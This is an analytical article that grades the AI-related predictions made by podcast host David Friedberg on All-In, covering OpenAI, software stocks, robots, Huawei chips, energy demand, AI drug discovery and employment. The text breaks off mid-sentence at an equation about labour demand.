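# David Friedberg's AI forecasts on the All-In podcast, scored

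## What did Friedberg predict about AI, and how can a podcast pick be scored?

David Friedberg is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-hosts *All-In*, a weekly podcast on technology, markets and politics. He worked at Google in its early years and then founded the Climate Corporation, which used weather data to sell insurance and advice to farmers. Monsanto bought the company in 2013. He later set up The Production Board, a holding company for start-ups in food, farming and biology, and now runs the crop-breeding company Ohalo. His co-hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and Jason Calacanis, are also technology investors, and Calacanis moderates. Friedberg explains the science on the show, where he is nicknamed the "Sultan of Science".

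Friedberg has some commercial interest in what he forecasts. In January 2025, the month he picked robots as the year's business winner, he said Ohalo was looking at robots for its test farms. That makes him a possible customer, so he benefits if robots get cheaper and better, and he has a reason to know what is on sale. But when he picked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in January 2023, he told the others he was not an investor.

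### The prediction episodes and his AI picks

Each January the hosts record a prediction episode, in which everyone names a pick in each of a fixed set of categories. *E110*, the January 2023 episode, had ten: political winner and loser, business winner and loser, business deal, most contrarian belief, best- and worst-performing asset, most anticipated trend and most anticipated media. The same ten appear in the show notes for the episode released on 10 January 2026. According to the published time stamps, the hosts spent just over eight and a half minutes on the business winner in each year, or about two minutes per host. A host usually gives a name and some reasons, but rarely a number.

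Most of Friedberg's picks have nothing to do with AI. For grading, a pick counts as an AI pick if it is about an AI company or product, or if his stated reason for it was the progress or spread of AI or robots. His pick for best-performing asset of 2023 does not count, though it might look like an early bet on AI hardware. He chose a group of industrial companies that included makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, but his reason was government spending on infrastructure and secure supply chains.

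The table has his AI picks, together with some dated forecasts from ordinary episodes.

| Date | Category | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Business winner | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | Anticipated media | AI-made media: novels, a symphony, short films from AI scripts, interactive games |
| January 2024 | Business loser | Vertical SaaS companies (probably his pick) |
| January 2025 | Business winner | Robots and autonomous hardware |
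| January 2025 | Worst-performing asset | Enterprise software |
| October 2025 | Ordinary episode | AI will create a huge need for power over the next 5 or 10 years |
| Autumn 2025 | Ordinary episode | Natural gas will probably meet that need for five years, with nuclear power a big part of the answer later |
| October 2025 | Ordinary episode | Employers will recruit workers into new jobs before the old ones disappear |
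| January 2026 | Business winner | Huawei, for its AI chips |

Vertical SaaS is subscription software built for one industry, such as dentistry or construction, and usually priced per user. Enterprise software is business software in general, so the 2025 pick is broader than the 2024 one. The 2024 entry is also the least certain, because its source does not match picks to hosts. That source, Summify's *E160*, is a machine-written summary of that year's episode that lists vertical SaaS, the German economy and the valuations of professional sports teams among the business losers. Friedberg probably made the vertical SaaS pick, since he bet against enterprise software a year later.

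### Rules for grading

A grade should rest on Friedberg's own words, because a paraphrase tends to make a loose remark firmer. For example, some weeks before the prediction episode, he offered an "early prediction for 2026" about Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and chips. All-In Predictions' *Friedberg* (2025), a page on a fan-made site that tracks the hosts' forecasts, restates the remark as a forecast that by the end of 2026 Huawei will publicly announce AI chips and begin making them in high volume at relatively low cost, and that the chips will compete with leading Western ones in at least some uses. The page also quotes Friedberg, who says Huawei can make chips that "start to rival" expensive ones for certain applications, "probably in reasonably short order". He did not predict an announcement, and "reasonably short order" is much vaguer than a deadline of 31 December.

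The deadline for a pick from a prediction episode is 31 December of the year in question. For a remark in an ordinary episode, the fair deadline is whatever horizon Friedberg gave, which is often far away. He placed the change in jobs in "the decade ahead" and the rise in power demand over five or ten years, so neither can get a final grade before 2030, though early evidence can show which way things are going.

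The outcome of a pick and the stated reason for it need separate grades. Friedberg thought OpenAI might do well by supplying tools to start-ups, much as Amazon's cloud business does. If OpenAI had done well only by selling subscriptions to the public, the pick would have been right but that reason would have been wrong. Separate grades help show whether he understands AI, since a host can easily pick a rising company for a bad reason.

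The score for a pick of a share or other asset is its return from the recording date to 31 December, minus a benchmark's return over the same period. The benchmark is the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, unless the host named another. A stock that gains 12% while the index gains 20% has lagged by eight percentage points, which counts in favour of someone who picked it as a loser. This test is more generous than taking picks literally, which would fail almost every pick for "best-performing asset" because another asset will nearly always do better.

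Scoring a pick from 1 January would credit the host with price moves that had already happened, because the hosts record several days into the year. During the recording of *E110*, news broke that OpenAI was in talks to sell shares at a valuation of about $29 billion, which dates the recording to about 5 January 2023. For the following year, All-In Predictions' *E160* (2025) gives the episode's release time as 05:48 GMT on Saturday 6 January 2024. That was still Friday evening in California, so Friday's closing prices are a sensible starting point.

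Scoring a pick that covers a whole sector also requires choosing what to measure. In January 2026 the hosts looked back at enterprise software and cited the shares of two companies, ServiceNow and Workday, according to Video Highlight's *All-In's 2026 Predictions*, another machine-written summary. Two companies are a small sample of an industry, so a broad software index is the better test unless Friedberg named those two in advance.

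Five grades cover the possible results:

- Right: what he described happened by the deadline.
- Partly right: a part of the claim that can stand by itself came true and another part did not.
- Wrong: it did not happen.
- Not yet decided: the deadline is still ahead. Grades for the 2026 picks, given as of 6 December 2026, are provisional for this reason.
- Cannot be scored: no result would have counted against the claim.

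### Why there is no single score

Researchers who study forecasting often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a person stated and what happened. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and one who always says 50% ends up with 0.25.

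Friedberg gave no probability p for his picks, and treating each one as a certainty would misrepresent him because his confidence varied. In *E110* he called OpenAI "way too obvious to be anything else this year". In the same episode he suggested that Apple might buy something as unexpected as Disney or a car company, and said he "could be completely wrong on this one". If the Apple prediction failed, it would add 1 to the sum when scored as a certainty, but 0.01 when given a 10% chance. The scorer's choice of probability would create that hundredfold difference. The format makes this worse because a host has to name one favourite out of hundreds of candidates, and even a sensible choice may have only a small chance of coming first.

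The hosts occasionally give numbers. Their forecasts of American economic growth in 2026 ranged from 4.6% to 6.2%, with AI as one of the drivers, according to Shortform's *All-In's 2026 Predictions*. Anyone can check these forecasts against the official figure, but that figure will not show how much of the growth came from AI.

A simple hit rate would be a rough measure. With seven of ten picks correct, the standard error on that 70% would be about 14 percentage points even if the picks were independent. These picks are not independent. The bets against vertical SaaS and against enterprise software rest on much the same idea, so a single trend could make both right or both wrong.

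"Biggest winner" is also hard to score because almost any good year for OpenAI would have fit Friedberg's description. He said the company might succeed in 2023 by supplying infrastructure to start-ups, striking a huge deal with Microsoft, powering Microsoft's Bing search engine, or building its own products. He also praised it as an investor in other companies, and said that by the end of the year people would call it one of the top technology companies in Silicon Valley. He did not say whether he meant revenue, valuation or users, and he named no rivals for it to beat. But he thought it "inevitable" that OpenAI would receive an investment of more than a billion dollars that year, a claim that could prove false. When a pick includes a claim this specific, the grade should give it more weight.

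Friedberg's media pick from the same episode is even less firm. He said "we could see" the first published novel written by AI, and "could" commits him to very little. "First" is also ambiguous, because it depends on how much a human editor can change before the book no longer counts as written by AI.

When challenged later about his 2024 pick on nuclear weapons, Friedberg answered that he had only said the probability rose. That may be what he meant, but it leaves almost nothing to check. Suppose the chance of some nuclear event in a year had doubled from 1% to 2%. A year without one would then have been 98% likely instead of 99%, so its absence is hardly evidence either way. Grading the claim would require good estimates of the risk before and after the supposed rise, made by somebody else. Without them, the pick belongs under "cannot be scored", as does any AI forecast of his that says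 only that something has become more likely.

### How reliable are the records?

The recordings are the final authority, but each runs well over an hour, and most people will learn of the picks from transcripts and summaries, which vary a good deal.

The published text of *E110* is a full transcript without speaker labels, apparently produced by speech-recognition software. The conversation usually makes clear who is talking. The OpenAI pick comes straight after "freeberg" is invited to promote one of his own investments, and the pick about AI-made media follows a joke asking him for a documentary on veganism. But in a recap of the business losers for 2022, Palihapitiya's choice of Visa and Mastercard seems to have been transcribed as "which must have used a MasterCard", directly after Friedberg's name. A reader relying on the transcript could easily attribute both men's picks to Friedberg.

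Machine summaries introduce other errors. Video Highlight lists Friedberg's robotics pick under a heading about business predictions "for 2025 and beyond", a few lines above Huawei. He had made the robotics pick the previous January, and the hosts were only recalling it before making new predictions. Someone skimming the page could list both as forecasts for 2026.

The hosts' own recaps also need checking. In a published translation of the January 2026 episode, Calacanis names enterprise software as Friedberg's business loser for 2025. Friedberg's pick in that category was actually three aerospace and defence companies, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and software was his pick for worst-performing asset. In Video Highlight's summary, the hosts correctly recall software as his worst-performing asset. This suggests that Calacanis had it right and the translation introduced the error,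 though a machine summary is weak evidence and only the recording can settle the point. The error matters for grading because a software company can report higher sales in a year when its shares fall, so a losing business and a losing asset need different tests.

The largest collection is the fan-made tracker All-In Predictions, which had 580 predictions under Friedberg's name when its page was last updated, on 29 November 2025. Ten picks a year from 2023 to 2025 would make only about thirty, so nearly all of the rest must be remarks from ordinary conversation. They include a guess that a Californian tax on high incomes will be extended and a belief that computers will run on light by the end of the century. Remarks like these are useful, but anyone searching hundreds of them afterwards can find a few that look prophetic or foolish. The January picks don't carry this risk, because the hosts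 make them knowing that people will come back to them.

Each entry has a restated claim, a quotation, usually a link to the video, and a written verdict. The verdicts all have the same layout and rely heavily on Wikipedia, which suggests that a language model wrote them. The grading is also inconsistent. On the 2024 page, one forecast about the war in Ukraine was correct about Russian gains on the ground but incorrect about the collapse of Western support, and All-In Predictions graded it "wrong". Palihapitiya's forecast about the Koch network's political spending was also correct in one part and doubtful in another, but All-In Predictions graded it "ambiguous". Each grade may be defensible, but a count of them would not mean much.

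The tracker is therefore most useful as an index for finding when Friedberg raised a subject and roughly what he said. It links to the recording, where tone and context are easier to judge. Checking whether he was right requires share prices, company accounts and official statistics.

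## Was he right about AI companies, software, robots, chips and power?

### OpenAI in 2023

The firmest prediction in Friedberg's first AI pick was that OpenAI would receive an investment of more than a billion dollars, and this came true within three weeks. On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a "multibillion dollar investment" that press reports put at $10 billion. In February Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that ran on an OpenAI model, which he had also suggested.

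Both forecasts were less daring than they look now. The press had reported talks about a new Microsoft investment in October 2022, and The Information, a technology news site, had described the Bing plan a few days before the hosts recorded. Friedberg drew a sensible conclusion from these reports.

OpenAI was discussing a share sale at about $29 billion when he made the pick. By late 2023, according to All-In Predictions, another sale valued it at about $86 billion, almost three times as much. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI models, gained much more in dollar terms that year, adding over $800 billion in market value. But the pick was right, because Friedberg never said how to measure a winner and OpenAI did become one of the top technology companies in Silicon Valley, as he said it would.

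His reasons were mostly right too, partly because he gave so many. OpenAI said in November 2023 that two million developers were building on its tools, so it had become a supplier to start-ups much as he described. It also said that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week, but Friedberg had mentioned OpenAI's own products only briefly, near the end of his list.

### Vertical SaaS and the spread trade in 2024

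The vertical SaaS pick for 2024 was Friedberg's. All-In Predictions attributes it to him and cites an essay from that year written in direct response to him. He said these companies would "get smacked this year" because customers paying thousands of dollars per user could now build their own tools cheaply with generative AI. His example was a $5,000-a-seat tool that he had seen a customer cancel.

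The leading vertical companies had a good year. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, had net retention above 120%, meaning its existing customers, counting those who left, were spending over 20% more than a year earlier. Procore, which serves the construction industry, grew by about 30%, and Toast, which serves restaurants, by more than 20%. Prices weren't collapsing either, since about 22% of subscription software companies raised theirs in 2024, by an average of 27% on the plans affected.

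These figures are biased because they come mostly from the strongest companies. The same tracker cites a report by Software Equity Group, an investment bank, in which median growth among vertical companies fell and the bottom quarter did very badly. Software contracts also often run for a year or more, so customers' decisions to leave in 2024 might not show up in the accounts until later. But the pick was still wrong, because Friedberg named the year and there was no sign of companies replacing these products on a large scale.

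In the same episode he proposed a spread trade. He would buy shares in cloud providers with AI tools and "go short" vertical software, meaning bet against those shares. His profit would be the difference between the two groups' returns.

The hosts said that in 2024 Google gained 36%, Microsoft 14% and Amazon 46%, an average of 32%. No good index covers vertical software alone. The nearest is probably the BVP Nasdaq Emerging Cloud Index, which covered 67 subscription software companies and rose 14.3%. An investor who bought $100 of the cloud providers and shorted $100 of the software companies would have made $32 on the first and lost $14.30 on the second, for a profit of $17.70 before costs.

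| What the investor bets against | Its gain in 2024 | Result of the trade, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BVP Nasdaq Emerging Cloud Index | 14.3% | +17.7 |
| iShares Expanded Tech-Software fund | 23.4% | +8.6 |
| Three equal holdings: Toast doubles, two others stay flat | 33.3% | −1.3 |

The iShares fund is a worse match because it holds Microsoft, so the investor would be betting against a company that the other side of the trade bets on. The last row is hypothetical but plausible, since Toast's shares nearly doubled that year. One such company in a small basket could have wiped out the profit.

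The trade could make money without any harm to software companies, because it only needed their shares to gain less than 32%. The short side lost money in both of the real cases. The cloud providers beat the S&P 500, which returned about 25%, by 7 points, and the BVP index trailed it by 10.7 points, which together make up the 17.7-point gap. So software shares lagged even though the businesses were growing. The figures cover the calendar year, including four trading days before the episode came out, but those days are unlikely to account for the whole gap. The trade was right, but it is weak evidence that customers would build their own software.

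### Licensing deals for training data

Friedberg also correctly predicted that owners of films, journalism and other content would license it for generative AI, with "a couple of blockbuster deals" during 2024. In May, News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI that press reports valued at more than $250 million. Reddit disclosed data contracts worth about $203 million over two to three years. In September, the film studio Lionsgate let Runway, a maker of AI video tools, train a model on its library of more than 20,000 titles.

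He was less accurate about what the deals would be for. He imagined a studio like Disney licensing part of its library "so people can generate on demand video games or content". The News Corp deal let OpenAI train on articles and use them in answers, and Lionsgate wanted its model for its own productions. In December 2025, Disney finally announced a deal closer to his description, allowing people to make short videos of its characters with OpenAI's Sora.

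The sums were also small for some of the sellers. The News Corp deal averages about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of the company's revenue. But Reddit expected at least $66.4 million from its contracts in 2024, or about 5% of its revenue that year.

### Enterprise software in 2025 and after

In January 2025 Friedberg broadened his forecast, predicting that enterprise software would be the year's worst-performing asset. The iShares software fund rose by about 6% in 2025, while the S&P 500 rose by about 16%. The pick was right in that software lagged the benchmark, though it was not the worst asset, since oil and Bitcoin both fell.

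ServiceNow and Workday, the two companies the hosts mentioned when they looked back, fell by about 28% and 17%. Grading Friedberg on those two alone would make his forecast look better than it was. But the fund probably understates how badly ordinary business software stocks did, because it also holds Palantir, a data-analysis company whose shares more than doubled on enthusiasm for AI.

His reason is harder to confirm. ServiceNow's subscription revenue grew by about 21% in 2025, which would be surprising if customers were leaving to build their own tools. Its shares fell because investors would pay less for each dollar of that revenue, probably partly because they had started to worry about the future Friedberg described. They may turn out to be wrong about that future.

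The fear grew much stronger in early February 2026, after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released add-ons that let its assistant do legal, sales and finance work. Investors sold software shares until the fund was about 30% below its 2025 peak. This was too late to affect the 2025 grade, but it makes the 2024 pick look early as well as wrong. The sell-off took the fund back to roughly its level at the end of 2023, while the S&P 500 had gained more than 40%. Someone who bet against software when Friedberg first suggested it and held the bet for two years would have about broken even on that side of the trade and done very well against the market.

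### Robots and American factories

Friedberg picked robots and autonomous hardware as the business winner of 2025, which he called "the year of the robot". Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, did become more common. The market-research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments worldwide in 2025, and its competitor IDC estimated about 18,000, roughly six times as many as the year before. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, and its revenue more than quadrupled to about 1.7 billion yuan ($240 million).

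That is still a very small business. Nvidia takes in more than $240 million a day, and factories install over 500,000 conventional industrial robots a year. Many of Unitree's humanoids went to universities and research laboratories, which buy them for experiments rather than to replace workers.

Self-driving cars are better evidence for the pick. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said its rides more than tripled in 2025 to about 15 million. These were paid rides on public roads, and "autonomous hardware" clearly includes cars. The pick was partly right because robots spread quickly, but they were far from the year's biggest business winner.

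He also forecast large funding deals for hardware manufacturing in the United States, and there were several. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, added $100 billion to its planned investment in America in March 2025. *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), a survey of chip-factory projects, puts TSMC's total commitment at $165 billion. In August 2025 the US government turned grants it had promised to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. Anduril, a weapons start-up that is building a large factory in Ohio, raised $2.5 billion from private investors.

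Some of these deals are less impressive than their headline figures suggest. TSMC's total covers many years of spending, and most of the Intel money was an old subsidy in a new form. The survey lists TSMC's first Arizona factory as a 2025 project and the next two for 2026 and 2027, but gives no date for Intel's planned site in Ohio. Samsung has resumed construction in Texas after a pause. Friedberg predicted deals, not finished factories, so this forecast was right.

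### Nuclear power and gas

The score for Friedberg's 2025 prediction of a nuclear build-out in the United States depends on whether the year's many announcements count. In May President Trump set a target of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. In October the government agreed a plan with the reactor designer Westinghouse and its owners for at least $80 billion of new reactors.

But nobody started building a large commercial reactor in the country in 2025. In Michigan, the energy company Holtec worked on reopening a plant that had closed in 2022, which adds power but is not a new reactor. In Wyoming, TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, built the non-nuclear parts of its plant while it waited for a permit to build the reactor. The forecast earns a "partly right" because the build-out exists mainly in plans.

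Friedberg seemed to have a realistic idea of the delay. That autumn, he said there was "no question" that AI would create a huge need for power. He then said, in a remark that All-In Predictions quotes, that nuclear "takes at least five years", so the answer for the next five was "probably gas, natural gas".

The early evidence is mixed. Some of the largest AI sites rely on gas turbines, including the Colossus data centre in Memphis and OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. But across the American grid, developers planned to add mostly solar panels and batteries in 2026. Early that year, the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, said these made up nearly four-fifths of the 86 gigawatts of planned new capacity, and gas about 7%.

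Capacity figures understate gas's contribution, because a gas plant can run all day, while a solar farm produces nothing at night and a battery only stores power. The figures also cover all electricity users, not just AI. The best test would be the share of data centres' additional electricity that comes from gas. Nobody can measure that for the full period until 2030, so the forecast is still undecided. Buyers of large gas turbines already face waits of several years, so some gas plants ordered for AI may miss Friedberg's five-year deadline.

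### Chinese technology shares and defence contractors

Two of his other picks for 2025 don't count toward his AI score because AI was not his main reason for either. He correctly expected Chinese technology stocks to do well. The Hang Seng Tech index of companies listed in Hong Kong rose about 23%, some seven percentage points more than the S&P 500. AI probably helped, since the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 made investors more interested in the sector.

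Friedberg was wrong to pick Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon as his business losers. Boeing delivered 600 airliners, up from 348 the year before. Sales at RTX, Raytheon's parent company, rose by about 10%, and its shares gained more than 50%. Only Lockheed had a poor year, with a large loss on a secret aircraft programme and a share price that hardly moved.

### Huawei in 2026

According to Video Highlight, Friedberg chose Huawei as the business winner for 2026 because he thought its chip-manufacturing partnerships would do better than people in the West expected. The launch of new AI chips alone would be weak evidence that he was right, because Huawei had already published a schedule in September 2025 with its Ascend 950 chips due in 2026. In his early version of the pick, he made the riskier claims that China had an undisclosed lithography technology and that Huawei could use it to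 make chips cheaply and in very high volume.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. All-In Predictions notes that SiCarrier, a Chinese equipment maker, has openly described a version of this method for finer circuits than Huawei's current AI chips have. China therefore has a publicly known way to make better chips, and there is no public evidence that it is using a secret method.

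There has been some progress along that route. TechInsights' *Outlook Summit Series* reports that Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone contains a processor made with N+3, the newest process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. But AI chips are much larger than phone chips, and a flaw in the silicon is more likely to spoil a large chip. Success with phone chips therefore does not mean that SMIC can make AI chips the same way at a reasonable cost.

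Huawei has also promoted "LogicFolding", a way of stacking circuits to get more from each chip without finer printing. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® Huawei Advanced packaging Moore's Law* describes LogicFolding as a new name for advanced packaging, and points out that engineers have had such ideas for five decades but made little use of them because of cost and heat. Stacked chips are hard to cool, which is a serious problem for AI chips because they run near full power for long periods.

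American Affairs, a policy journal, gives a more optimistic account of the wider effort. It describes a network around Huawei of about 2,000 companies and some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography, and argues that the American attempt to hold China back at such choke points has failed. Yet it reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is aiming for roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, which would leave Huawei with much still to do at the end of 2026.

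The evidence on output goes against Friedberg. At the end of November 2025, All-In Predictions reported that Huawei planned to keep its next Ascend chips on 7-nanometre-class production, an older generation of chipmaking, through at least 2026. Huawei and SMIC also still had trouble with capacity and yield (the share of chips that work), which limits how many chips Huawei can sell and raises the cost of each one.

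The evidence on use supports Friedberg better. Large computing clusters already ran on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which cost less in China than Nvidia's top chips. Huawei's chips generally performed worse than Nvidia's latest but were competitive for some AI work, and Friedberg said only that they could "start to rival" others for certain applications. That part of his claim holds up, but it was largely true before 2026.

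As of 6 December 2026, the pick is provisionally partly right. Huawei's chips are a cheaper alternative for some AI work, but the secret technology and very high-volume production remain unproven. It will be easier to judge whether Huawei had a winning year once it publishes its 2026 accounts.

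## Was he right about science, media, productivity and jobs?

### Drugs and gene editing

Friedberg picked discovery by AI as his trend for 2024. He expected models to predict which drugs, materials or production methods would work, so laboratories would need less trial and error. "I'm excited about seeing what comes to market this year," he said, and he was sure the show would feature something "discovered in software" that "works".

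He later counted this as a success, citing heavy investment in the field and a Nobel Prize for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Both claims are accurate. Xaira, a drug-discovery start-up, launched in April 2024 with more than $1 billion. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of that year's chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. But AlphaFold2 dates from 2020, so the prize is little evidence of what anyone discovered in 2024, and the funding mostly reflects investors' hopes.

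All-In Predictions graded the forecast "right" for a different reason. In May 2024 the show's science segment covered OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor that the biotech company Profluent designed using language models trained on natural gene-editing proteins. In human cells it cut DNA at least about as well as the standard tool and made fewer cuts in the wrong places. The editor is a good example of what Friedberg had in mind, but coverage on the show is a very easy test, because he explains the science there and could help the prediction come true by suggesting a topic. OpenCRISPR-1 is a free tool for researchers and is still some way from being a treatment.

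A stricter test is whether AI-designed drugs work in patients and win approval. None had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill due for an FDA decision in early 2027. It may not count, because the company Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. Among earlier candidates, one company dropped its drug in Phase 1, and another drug failed in Phase 2a. Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (July 2026) still treated the approach's success as an open question.

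The two tests give different answers mainly because trials are slow. Drugs go through three phases, which test safety, then signs of benefit, then benefit in a large group. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third. Multiplied together, these rates mean that only 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter trials reach an application for approval. The trials can take more than six years, so a drug that entered them in January 2024 had no realistic chance of reaching the market that year, however good the AI was.

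So the lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI drug discovery. Having many drugs in trials wouldn't be strong evidence for it either, since AI might find candidates faster without making them more likely to work.

The best clinical result from 2024 came from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for its lung drug rentosertib. The company gave the drug or a placebo to 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could easily produce a different result.

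Friedberg's forecast was partly right. Discoveries made in software worked in cells and, in one small trial, seemed to work in patients, but no AI-discovered drug reached the market.

### AI news and video games

Friedberg's media picks did worse. His 2024 pick was wrong. He predicted "a series of products" offering video news with AI-generated presenters, where a viewer could ask for less about the Middle East and more about Wall Street. All-In Predictions found nothing that fitted. Channel 1, a start-up, had demonstrated AI presenters and planned an app for 2024, but there was no sign that the app came out. Neus AI had an AI presenter and personalised briefings, but it had existed since 2022. NewsVoice, which lets listeners ask follow-up questions, arrived in early 2025 and is mainly audio. His 2025 pick, AI-driven video games, was partly right. In May 2025 *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader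 who used a language model to talk with players. About a fifth of that year's new games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, disclosed some use of generative AI, mostly to make artwork, sound and text. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could generate a world as someone explored it, but only for a few minutes at a time, and it was a research preview rather than a game on sale.

### Economic growth and productivity

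In January 2026 Friedberg forecast that the American economy would grow by 4.6% that year. Sacks said about 5%, Palihapitiya 5% to 6.2%, and Calacanis 4% to 5%. Friedberg's number, which Shortform calls conservative, was conservative only compared with his co-hosts' forecasts. The median forecast of Federal Reserve officials a month earlier was 2.3%. In the forty years to 2025, growth had exceeded 4.6% only in 1999 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

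The hosts had some encouraging figures to draw on. Official statistics showed that productivity, or output per hour of work, had risen at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. The Atlanta Federal Reserve's running estimate of fourth-quarter economic growth had just doubled to 5.4%.

Neither figure was a good guide to 2026. An annualized rate assumes that one quarter's change continues for a year, so it exaggerates temporary jumps. Productivity was only about 1.9% higher than a year earlier. The Atlanta estimate had doubled because the trade deficit fell sharply, which has little to do with AI. The first official estimate for that quarter, published in February 2026, was 1.4%, and government statisticians later lowered it. A government shutdown reduced growth by about one percentage point.

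A weak end to 2025 made Friedberg's forecast harder to reach, because annual growth compares the average size of the economy in one year with its average size the year before, and 2026 began from a lower starting point. To grow 4.6% for 2026 as a whole, the economy would have had to grow at an annual rate of nearly 6% in every quarter. The first full-year estimate comes out in early 2027, so the grade is "not yet decided", but the forecast is very unlikely to come true.

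Economists also disagree about how much of the recent growth came from AI. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only about 4% of the economy. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI investment contributed close to zero to growth in 2025.

Most of the gap comes from imports. If a company spends $1 billion on servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. Furman's 92% figure leaves out this subtraction, and he also pointed out that other investment might have been higher without the AI boom. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much growth the country would have lost without AI.

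Both figures are about building AI, but much of the hosts' optimism was about using it, where the measured effect is even smaller. All-In Predictions reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, found that AI had done little for national productivity by 2025.

Friedberg did have an example of such a gain from his own company. The company paid about $500,000 a year for 100 employees to use the $5,000-a-seat software he cited in his argument against vertical SaaS. In January 2024 he said that one of his engineers had built a replacement and that the company would "roll it out in Q1". All-In Predictions found no public record of whether it did. The saving would be impressive if the replacement worked, but someone would have to maintain it, and only people at the company know what that cost.

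### Recruiting before replacement

In October 2025 Friedberg predicted that, as AI changed employment in the United States, employers would offer drivers and other threatened workers better-paid jobs in new industries before the old jobs disappeared. He said "a recruiting cycle precedes the elimination of old jobs".

He gave this forecast a decade, so it is still undecided, and it may be hard to grade even in 2035. According to All-In Predictions, the consulting firm McKinsey and the World Economic Forum expect most of the automation to come between 2030 and 2060. In that case, few of the old jobs would have disappeared by his deadline.

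There is some evidence that employers are competing for workers. The hosts discussed a report that Ford could not fill mechanics' jobs paying up to $160,000 a year. But a mechanic needs years of training to earn that much, so a driver who loses work in the meantime can't simply take the job. For Friedberg's sequence to hold, employers would have to pay for the training early, while the drivers were still working.

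Office jobs are a better place to look for early effects, because chatbots spread there first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare jobs that AI can do much of, such as programming and customer service, with jobs that it can do little of. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even within the same firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

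In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025) found a similar pattern among 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, mostly because of slower hiring rather than layoffs.

This doesn't fit well with Friedberg's scenario, in which an employer lures a worker away from a job that later disappears. If the job disappears because a company stops hiring beginners, there is nobody in it to recruit, and the people who lose out are those who would have been hired next.

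Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and matched their answers to official records. It found that using chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. A study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, which All-In Predictions also cites, found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole.

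These results may be compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, so a 13% fall among them would barely show in national totals. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, looked for both effects in American survey data. They found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They also found that young people started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant.

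### The hosts' argument about graduates

Calacanis picked young white-collar workers as a business loser for 2026 because companies were automating entry-level tasks instead of training graduates to do them. Friedberg thought culture was to blame as well. According to Video Highlight's summary, the cultural argument was that graduates were badly organised and lacked motivation, colleges had lowered admission standards during the pandemic, and some young people could rely on their parents' money.

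The payroll study compares young people in different jobs. If a whole generation had become harder to employ, its members should have had trouble everywhere, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds kept growing in less exposed jobs, such as health aides. Weaker college education, a narrower explanation Friedberg could offer, is unlikely to be the main cause. Exposed jobs do employ more graduates, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found the same decline in exposed occupations where few workers have degrees.

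AI may not explain all of it either. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back around the time ChatGPT came out. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of this effect, though a firm short of money might well cut its junior programmers first. The evidence fits Calacanis's explanation better than the cultural one, but Friedberg was right that automation was probably not the only cause.

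Sacks took the opposite view from Calacanis and predicted that AI would increase demand for knowledge workers. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can raise total demand for it. He argued that cheaper code would lead companies to commission more software. His other example was radiology, where AI makes scans cheaper, so doctors order more of them and hospitals still need radiologists to check the results.

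Whether this works depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose prices fall in line with the labour needed for each unit of output. Then

employment is proportional to a^(1 − e)

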